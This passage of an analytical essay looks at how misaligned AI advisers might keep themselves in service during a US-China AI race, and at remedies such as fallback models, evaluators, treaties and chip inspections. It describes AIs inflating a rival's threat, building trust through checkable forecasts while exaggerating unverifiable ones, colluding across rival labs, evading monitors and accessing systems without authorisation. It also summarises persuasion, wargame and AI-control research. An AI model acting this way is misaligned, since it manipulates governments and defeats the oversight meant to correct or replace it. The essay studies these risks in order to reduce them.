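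Another reader doubted that the AIs would get the chance to conspire. Companies could give an AI one task at a time and erase its memory after each, so it never learned who had sent the request or what had happened before. That would make a conspiracy much harder, but it would also make the AI less useful. A close race would put pressure on a company or government to let its AI remember more and work longer without supervision.

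## Could an AI create or increase the fear itself?

A government may learn what a rival's AI can do partly from its own AI, which sorts intelligence and drafts reports. If that AI is misaligned, it could make the rival look more dangerous, and so make itself harder for the government to give up.

The earlier calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a faction would have an 80 percent chance of staying ahead with a replacement, values life under the rival's controlled AI at 0.8, and sees a 10 percent chance that the rival's AI is misaligned. It should drop its own AI if the risk that it is misaligned is above about 6 percent. Now suppose the AI persuades its backers that a replacement would have only a 40 percent chance of staying ahead, because the rival is close behind, and that life under the rival's controlled AI would be worth only 0.3. The limit rises to 44 percent,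 though neither AI has changed.

### The arms race of 2028

*AI 2027* tells a story of this kind. In the ending where the committee votes to keep Agent-4, its successor, Agent-5, secretly serves Agent-4's interests. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computers, and officials almost always accept its advice. Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what is going on. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

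Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build terrifying drones, robots and missiles, and to make a nuclear first strike possible. It promises that within a few months it can deliver weapons that resist all of this. The generals put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States. Both countries waive regulations for new factories run by the AIs, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month.

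Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say whether the first warnings are true, but this soon makes little difference because each country starts building the weapons that the other fears.

The sham peace treaty of 2029 is also the AIs' idea. Their joint successor, Consensus-1, is officially meant to make America and China flourish. The AIs of both sides design its hardware together, and international monitors watch as America ceremonially moves its chips over to the new model. The monitors can confirm that the old AI is gone, but they can't confirm Consensus-1's goals, and Consensus-1 has no rival left. Under the treaty, the AIs keep the factories and weapons they were given out of fear.

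The episode is a weaker example of fear of replacement than it appears, because Agent-5 has already defeated the systems that monitor it and does not need a Chinese threat to stay in service. It uses the threat to get into the armed forces and build faster. It is also far more intelligent than any human by then, and the generals seem to have no other source of information they trust. A suspect AI that people could still switch off would have a harder task.

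### How a provocation works

Economists have studied how a third party can push two rivals into conflict. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models two countries, A and B, that each choose between an aggressive action and a peaceful one. Aggression harms the country that chooses it, and neither country knows how much the other would lose. Both want the other to be peaceful, but each is more inclined to be aggressive if it expects the other to be, as in a trust dilemma.

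The third party is a provocateur who wants A to be aggressive and B to stay peaceful. He knows A's cost, and everyone knows what he wants. He can only make a public statement before the two countries choose.

In an example with invented numbers, each country's cost of aggression is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A country gains 2, minus that cost, if it is aggressive against a peaceful opponent, and loses 6 if it stays peaceful against an aggressive one. Without a provocateur, a country is aggressive if its cost is below 3.3, which happens a third of the time.

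The provocateur speaks only if A's cost is between 3.4 and 4.4. At that cost, A would stay peaceful if left alone but turn aggressive out of fear. When B hears the statement, it concludes that A is about to become aggressive, so B becomes aggressive too unless its own cost is above 6. A therefore faces a 60 percent chance that B will be aggressive, which is enough to make A aggressive.

The provocation works even though everyone knows the provocateur's motive. A already knows how averse it is to conflict, so it learns nothing from his statement. It responds because it expects B to react. B reacts because it can infer from the statement that A is wavering. If A were firmly peaceful, the provocateur would have kept quiet, since speaking would only have made B more hostile.

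His silence does some harm too, because B infers from it that A is not one of the waverers, who would have stayed peaceful if nobody had provoked them. The remaining possibilities are slightly more worrying, so B's chance of being aggressive rises from 33 to 35 percent.

| | No provocateur | Provocateur in one country | Provocateur in each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries peaceful | 44% | 36% | 33% |
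| Both countries aggressive | 11% | 18% | 21% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that a single provocateur always leaves both countries worse off, even if country A wanted to be aggressive anyway. A second provocateur adds to the danger in this example, but with other numbers it could make peace more likely.

One of their real cases is the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan's president had been moving troops to the Afghan border and trying to suppress such groups. After the attack, India mobilised for war, and he moved the troops to the Indian border instead.

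### When a provocation fails

A provocateur has no power if aggression makes the other side back down, because A then has nothing to fear from B's reaction. He also achieves nothing if A's leaders have made up their minds. If he doesn't know what A's leaders want, he may misjudge them and make only B aggressive, the opposite of what he hoped for.

The two countries could also ignore him. If each expected the other to do so, neither would have a reason to react. But once they start reacting, it is hard to stop. Each wants the other to be peaceful whatever it plans to do itself, so a country's appeal for calm doesn't show that its own intentions are peaceful. Looking weak may also hurt leaders politically. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran.

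An AI could be well placed to act as a provocateur. If it handled a government's internal messages, it would know how close the leaders were to changing their minds. It could also provoke the other side through actions instead of words. Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs gain extra power when the other side cannot tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to raise a test score, but if similar agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have suspected that someone ordered it.

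However, the model does not fit the warnings in *AI 2027*. The provocateur in the model needs B to hear him, but Agent-5 speaks privately to its own side's generals. It succeeds because they believe what it tells them about China, so explaining its success requires knowing when people believe a warning they can't check.

### Threats that are hard to check

In *When Can Politicians Scare Citizens Into Supporting Bad Policies?*, Lupia and Menning (2009) model a politician who can warn citizens of a threat, truthfully or not. Drawing on psychology, they assume that citizens respond partly subconsciously and process the warning inefficiently. In many similar models, people instead revise their beliefs by the correct rules of probability.

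Lupia and Menning argue against popular claims about how easily politicians can manipulate people with fear. According to ScienceBlog's *Politicians can use fear to manipulate the public*, manipulation is more likely if the topic is abstract and hard to observe, if the public does not understand it, or if people are unlikely to overcome their fear. Politicians are less likely to try it when people can easily see that a claim is false. Lupia and Menning also draw attention to distant issues and secretive leaders.

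A rival's AI meets most of these conditions. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what the model inside it can do. The worst dangers are in the future, few people understand the technology, and companies and governments keep their most advanced work secret. If the AI giving the warning is misaligned, it also has reasons to hide how it reached its conclusions.

A misaligned AI could build trust with accurate forecasts that are easy to check and exaggerate only in claims that are hard to check. If it predicts that a Chinese company will release a certain model by March, officials will know in April whether it was right. But a claim that China has a much better model in a secret laboratory could go untested for years.

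But Lupia and Menning write about citizens, not intelligence analysts. A defence ministry can have specialists study a claim for months and compare the AI's report with its spies' reports. Experiments on persuasion, though, only partly show whether those specialists would resist a persuasive AI.

### How persuasive is AI?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people, who had 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, these discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

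| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, in the first two experiments | 13.9 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation on average and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the individual estimates for human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

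The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

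Most of the AI's effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. By then, the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for an AI that advises officials than for one that campaigns, because officials may consult the same AI every day. The effect of a warning before a close vote, such as the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, would also need to last only an afternoon.

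According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a 2025 study led by Hackenburg had already found that rich factual detail mattered more to persuasion than a larger model or a message tailored to the listener. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) then used 60 of that study's policy issues and its most effective instructions for a persuasive chatbot to test whether a warning would protect people.

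In one experiment, three groups totaling 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points among people who received no warning and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying it as AI. The third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, and their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points. Knowing the motive therefore halved the effect but didn't remove it. The provocateur's statement works even though his motive is known, because each country fears the other's reaction. The people in this experiment had no such reason to respond, but the chatbot still changed their opinions.

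An official who suspected an AI adviser would be in a weaker position than the third group, who knew exactly what the chatbot's goal was, but would be better protected in other ways. The participants were members of the public who had volunteered for online studies, had little at stake and were discussing domestic policy, whereas the official would be estimating a foreign country's abilities with classified reports to hand. Knowledge did help somewhat in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed people, though even the better informed were not specialists.

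These experiments also leave open whether an AI would try. In each of them, researchers had told the AI to persuade people.

### AI in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models in simulated wars, but usually as the leaders rather than as their advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

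The models often deceived their opponents without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Yet its forecasts were fairly accurate, and GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be. This is weak evidence against the idea that models naturally exaggerate threats. However, the models had no reason to mislead themselves, and Payne did not test what they would tell a human who depended on them.

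Other simulations have had mixed results on how warlike the models are. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the situation. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues tested six models in four simulations based on real crises. The models justified their choices mostly by appealing to stability and cooperation, and used little adversarial reasoning.

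The design of the game may explain part of the difference. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. The players avoided war in the first two versions, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best.

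Small changes in wording can matter too. When Elbaum and Panter asked a small model to think about ways to reduce tension before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). An anxious official might have the opposite effect by asking only about worst cases. The AI could then increase the fear without any hidden goal.

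A warning also doesn't have to contain lies. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models escalated more when the researchers framed a dispute over Greenland around coercion. One reached the highest possible level of escalation but told few detected lies, because it defended its actions in legal and institutional language. A company that monitored its AI only for false statements could miss such advice.

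There appears to be no published case of a model exaggerating the threat from a rival, without being told to, when advising people. This is only weakly reassuring, because hardly anyone has looked and an exaggeration is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake when nobody knows what the rival has. A better test would put officials in a simulated crisis, give them an AI adviser and some independent evidence, and measure whether the AI's errors consistently favoured keeping it in service. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which used part of this design, non-experts made a judgement in a national security task, received correct or incorrect advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

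### What an AI would have to overcome

Intelligence agencies have satellites, intercepted messages and informants, so an AI that invented a Chinese weapons programme might be caught. That risk is smaller if the same AI processes all that material, because everything the government's many sources collect would then reach it through that AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine Agent-5 taking over work that occupies close to a million people in American intelligence, because it can examine every piece of data faster and more cheaply.

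Officials might also expose a fake too late. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers an inflammatory video that may or may not be genuine. Even if officials proved it false, the public might already be demanding a response. The same analysis notes that AI can challenge leaders' assumptions, so a well-designed AI adviser could also calm an unjustified fear.

A government could consult several AIs from different developers. Asking the same model repeatedly would not help because every copy has the same biases, as League and Dawson point out. By contrast, Elbaum and Panter describe a comparison of seven different models in which one recommended escalation far more often than another. If only one adviser is misaligned, the others' disagreement could reveal it. But their agreement would make a false warning more convincing if several had learned to exaggerate in the same way, or had made a deal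 as in *AI 2027*.

Rivals can also talk to each other directly. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that two countries could reduce the risk of conflict this way, because moderates on both sides could then recognise each other. This requires leaders to know that the messages really come from the other side's leaders. In *AI 2027*, the two governments negotiate, but with so much help from their AIs that they accept a treaty that serves only the AIs.

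Finally, an AI might add little to the fear. American companies and politicians were warning about Chinese AI long before an AI could have done so for them, and people can spread fear effectively without help. In *Fear as a Campaign Tool*, Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante (2026) studied the Ebola scare of 2014 through the Twitter posts and newsletters of candidates for Congress. Republicans talked about Ebola more during the scare, whether or not doctors had diagnosed a case nearby. Their posts predicted later public activity about Ebola, but not the reverse. Candidates who emphasized Ebola more also tended to do better in the election, though this does not prove that the fear won them votes.

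Opponents and journalists can answer a politician's public warnings, but an AI adviser's warnings may be secret, so few people would have the chance to object. Warnings that matched what politicians were already saying would also attract less suspicion. Even an investigator who read every report might be unable to tell whether the AI was manipulating its backers or had learned their fears from the text they trained it on.

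## What would break the trap?

A faction keeps a suspect AI as long as it thinks the risk that the AI is misaligned is below the highest risk it will accept. It might give the AI up if it learned that the risk was higher, or if something lowered its limit. Under the support condition, that limit depends on the removal cost multiplied by the value gap. In the earlier calculation, a faction with a poor replacement and a low opinion of its rival would accept a risk of up to 51 percent. Having a replacement with an 80 percent chance of staying ahead would alone lower the limit to 17 percent, and a better opinion of life under the rival's AI would alone lower it to 36 percent. Both changes together would lower it to 12 percent.

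Unlike the missiles in Cold War arms talks, a suspect AI may draft the negotiators' briefings or help inspectors check compliance, so each remedy also has to work when the AI is involved in it.

### A replacement that people trust

A company can make its newest AI easier to drop by keeping an older one ready. It would have to reserve enough chips to run the older model and make sure staff still knew how to work with it. OpenAI had such a fallback when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Hegseth's order on replaceable components could give the Pentagon one.

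The replacement has to be trustworthy as well as capable. If the one with an 80 percent chance of staying ahead also has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, the faction's limit goes back up from 17 to 33 percent, because switching could still leave it with a misaligned AI.

An older model may at least be too weak to do much harm, whatever its goals. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues built on this idea by treating GPT-4 as an untrustworthy programmer that might slip hidden flaws into its code, and the weaker GPT-3.5 as trusted. People could check only a small part of the work. In one arrangement, GPT-3.5 edited the code that looked most suspicious. In another, a second copy of GPT-4 reviewed the first copy's code, with precautions against collusion. Both worked substantially better than simpler methods. A faction could use an older model in this way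 to guard a suspect one during an investigation, instead of having to trust the suspect AI or drop it at once.

But GPT-4 wrote flawed code because the researchers told it to, and a much more capable AI might write flaws that the older model checking it could not recognise. The older model also falls further behind with each generation, until it is of little use for checking the new model or replacing it.

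The suspect AI could undermine this remedy if it helped maintain the older model that would replace it. Agents already write most of Anthropic's code, so the safest fallback is a copy of the older model that the company stored, with the tools for running it, before the suspect AI started work. The managers also shouldn't rely on the suspect AI to judge how good the older model is.

### A lead large enough to spend on safety

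Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to stop for six months at a critical moment. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes the same idea. One of the competing plans in its fictional 2028 election is to "burn the lead" through strong safety regulation, according to SmarterX.

The main objection is that people who have worked hard for a lead may refuse to give it up for safety, like the managers in *AI 2027* who saw no reason to stop when they were winning. In November 2026, after returning from a summit in China, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in an interview that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). To anyone who sees the lead as a defence, giving up part of it to work on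 safety would look like weakening that defence.

Efforts to gain a lead can also antagonise the rival. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The limits could give American companies more time to work on safety, but they could also convince Chinese officials that America's real aim is to contain China. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, the controls will matter less, and American officials will know less about how many chips it has.

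A company could promise to give up a set number of months of its lead if a model failed its tests. It would still have to estimate the lead, and a misaligned AI that helped with the estimate could keep itself in service by making the lead look short. Estimates based on rivals' released models would be harder to distort, though rivals may have better unreleased ones.

### Pauses that bind competitors

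A faction can drop a suspect AI without losing much of its lead if its rival stops for the same six months. A private agreement between AI companies might not be enough, because any of them could break it, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Congress could solve both problems by requiring every American company to stop.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

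| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

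Requiring approval before release might not stop a company from using a suspect model internally to build the next one. A limit on the growth of capabilities could, if it covered models in internal use. It would also slow all American developers together, so a company that dropped a suspect AI would have less to fear from domestic competitors. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months apart.

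None of these bills could bind China. Congress could partly address this by writing limits that tighten once China adopts similar ones, like Anthropic's commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Any regulator would probably also need AI to help with its evaluations, and should avoid using the model being evaluated or a closely related one that might share the same flaw.

### Making defeat less frightening

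A faction has less reason to keep a suspect AI if it expects life under the winner to be tolerable. Before anyone knows who will win, both sides could promise the loser a share of the wealth, access to the winning AI and a guarantee against interference. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a similar promise for AI companies, which would legally commit to giving away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The promise would cost a company little when it was made, because such profits would still be unlikely.

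The main difficulty is that the winner may no longer need to keep its promise. Courts can compel a company, at least while it is weaker than the state, but no court could compel a country that had just gained overwhelming military power. Suppose a promise, if kept, would raise the value of life under the rival's controlled AI from 0.3 to 0.8. If the faction were certain the winner would keep it, the risk the faction would tolerate would fall from 51 percent to 36 percent. If it saw only a 40 percent chance of that, the tolerated risk would fall only to 45 percent.

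Handing over some of the benefits before the contest ends would make the promise more credible. In *Plan A*, the United States and China offer other countries data centres on their own territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own soil, so it would have some leverage if the two countries broke their word. But that leverage might not last. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one. A fixed share of today's chips would then be worth little. In the scenario, the two countries agree to monitor each other's growth as well as their AI.

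The two governments would also have to agree on who gets what. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that *Plan A* makes a deal attractive to China by offering things Washington would refuse to give up, including access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Fear of losing control does not settle how to divide power, but it could make each government accept a worse share, since a government that expects the race to end in disaster gives up less by compromising.

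AI could help with enforcement. Rendall and colleagues note that very advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, for example if both put some of their weapons under a system that neither could override. But the guarantee would depend on the AI being trustworthy, and the misaligned AIs in *AI 2027* use such a peace deal as a sham to take power. In *Plan A*, people eventually give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, but this happens in a fictional 2040, after they have become very certain that the AIs are aligned. Such an arrangement cannot help a government decide what to do with a suspect AI now.

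### Outside evaluators and evidence that rivals can share

A faction may drop its AI if better evidence raises its estimate of the risk, even if its tolerance for risk stays the same. In a close race, a company might miss or hide such evidence. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

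| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of the nonprofit METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

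Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Broad access is valuable because a misaligned AI might cause trouble where nobody had planned to look, and METR's staff may notice it during ordinary work. OpenAI's evaluators can look only within their agreed scopes, but they come from four organisations with different methods, so a mistake by one is less likely to mislead everybody.

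Delays could matter more than redactions. The public can still learn that a model is dangerous from a report with a few missing paragraphs, but a complete report may be too late if it comes out a month after the company has put the model to work. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that depends on the company for access may find it hard to refuse. Bank examiners also have the power of the state behind them, whereas METR can report that Anthropic should stop using a model but cannot make Anthropic stop. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be closer to bank examiners.

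Evidence against one country's AI can also make the other's look worse, so both governments would need to see the evidence at about the same time and have some way to stop together.

They would also need a reason to believe it. In *AI 2027*, China refuses to let American specialists examine its AI because it suspects a trick. A government might be more willing to trust a test that its own scientists could inspect, repeat and run on their own models. But sharing tests has risks. Developers could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and sharing could reveal what each side's AI can do. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials valued safety talks for what they revealed about China's progress and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to share less.

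An embedded evaluator such as METR faces the same problem as a regulator if it relies on AI to read the company's records. It could use another developer's model and have people read a random sample of the records. The sample should include records that no AI has flagged, because a misaligned monitor could protect a suspect AI by flagging nothing.

### Correcting false beliefs about the rival

Some of the fear may rest on mistakes about what the other side intends. Alia Braley, Gabriel Lenz and colleagues studied such mistakes among American Democrats and Republicans in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023). They first asked 1,973 partisans how willing they were to break democratic norms and how willing they thought their opponents were. People who expected the other party to break more norms were more willing to accept it from their own.

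That pattern could have arisen because people who would break the rules assume that everybody else would too. Braley and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they told some partisans how their opponents had answered. The opponents were more committed to democratic norms than most people had thought. Participants who learned this became more committed to those norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

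In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested brief treatments on 32,059 Americans. Correcting false beliefs about the other party's views was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. Another was to emphasise the danger of democratic collapse, which resembles showing backers that a suspect AI threatens them too. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023), James Druckman and colleagues found that accurate information about the other party's voters also reduced legislators' support for such practices.

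These experiments measured what people said shortly after reading something reassuring. The reassurance came from opponents' survey answers, but Graham and Svolik found that voters often forgive their own party's candidates for undemocratic behaviour. A Democrat who learned that Republicans cherish democracy might be right about their opinions and still too trusting about how they would vote.

Many American politicians believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, though the available evidence suggests that its government is not. But beliefs about a rival state are harder to check than beliefs about a rival party. Researchers can survey thousands of Republicans, who have little reason to lie in an anonymous questionnaire, but not China's leaders, who would have every reason to sound peaceful whether they were or not. Those leaders could also change their minds next year. And an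 American official who learned that China was not racing would still have to worry about what it could build if it started.

States can reassure each other by doing things that a hostile government would find too damaging. Andrew Kydd explains this mechanism in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), and his main example of it working is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. Likewise, a country that was secretly racing would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, so inviting them would reassure its rival more than speeches could.

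An AI adviser could make such corrections easier or harder. It could collect Chinese policy documents that American politicians have overlooked, or leave them out of its summaries. Officials would be safer if some of them read Chinese and met their Chinese counterparts regularly.

### What inspectors could check

AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, but the chips it runs on are much easier to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and check how they were used. It would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, while letting people keep using existing AI. It would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made it easier to cheat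 on the agreement.

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement they propose would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that governments lack the will to do so, and that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the calculations, the agreement's limit in effect becomes ten times as generous.

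The AI Futures Project worked out a similar system in detail in *Plan A*, published in July 2026. In its announcement, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan's "verified slowdown", companies in several countries develop AI gradually and in the open, and reach superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, says in Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up the trained AI.

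In the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They then trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which need as much electricity as a power plant produces. They move the chips to licensed sites where each side can send auditors. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the necessary monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop.

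The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that the remaining 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That timeline depends heavily on the pace of research. A training run that would occupy all of a country's chips for one month would take 1.5 percent of them about five and a half years. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year, the hidden chips could finish it in less than two years. One training run is not a decisive advantage, and a small secret team might not find improvements that quickly. Still, inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips, which would be difficult because ideas are much easier to hide.

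The two governments in the scenario also try to avoid going too slowly. They raise the permitted level of AI together, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. They hope to use those AIs to solve alignment before the agreement collapses. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the American–Russian treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

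*Plan A* relies on AIs to police other AIs. The AIs work in guarded data centres, and copying one out over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. This would be a strong safeguard if the watchers were independent, but even AIs with conflicting goals might find it worthwhile to cover for each other against humans. By contrast, inspectors can check chip counts, electricity meters and locked doors without relying on an AI. These checks can show that a data centre is not training a more powerful model, but not whether the model already inside it is misaligned.

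### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official talks are much less ambitious. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start talks on AI safety. They held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

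The White House said that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

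Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). In June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, a quick call from Washington might prevent a crisis, provided Beijing believed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need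 a habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump still opposed global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

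Their most specific agreement, as Bessent described it, was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this extends the principle to other forces. Neither government has announced any way to check that the other is complying. The promise could also mean little if the human who approves an attack knows only what an AI has told him. Nothing the two governments have announced would slow AI development or make it easier for either to drop a suspect AI. The most they have done toward either is set up meetings where they could discuss it, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

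### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang suggested that threats could restrain countries that don't trust each other. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with cyberattacks that quietly spoiled its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are so vulnerable. They want states to make it more stable by setting clear rules about escalation, being open about what their data centres are doing, and building them far from cities.

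Sabotage would reduce a faction's chances if it keeps its AI, while the other ways of reducing the removal cost improve its chances if it drops the AI. In the example with a 51 percent limit, keeping the suspect AI guaranteed the lead. If the threat of sabotage cut that to an even chance, and an AI that fell behind did no harm, the limit would drop to 17 percent. This assumes that rivals would leave a safer replacement alone; if they attacked it too, the faction would gain less by switching. The calculation also leaves out the risk of war, which Katzke and Futerman consider one of the main reasons not to race.

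Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a state may not notice when its rival is close to superintelligence, and can't be confident that sabotage would stop it. Progress in AI is gradual and partly secret, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the proposed international agreement, concluded in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the deterrence proposal needed changes to meet the conditions for success. A threat deters people only if they know what would trigger it, and nobody has said how capable an AI must be before a rival may attack it.

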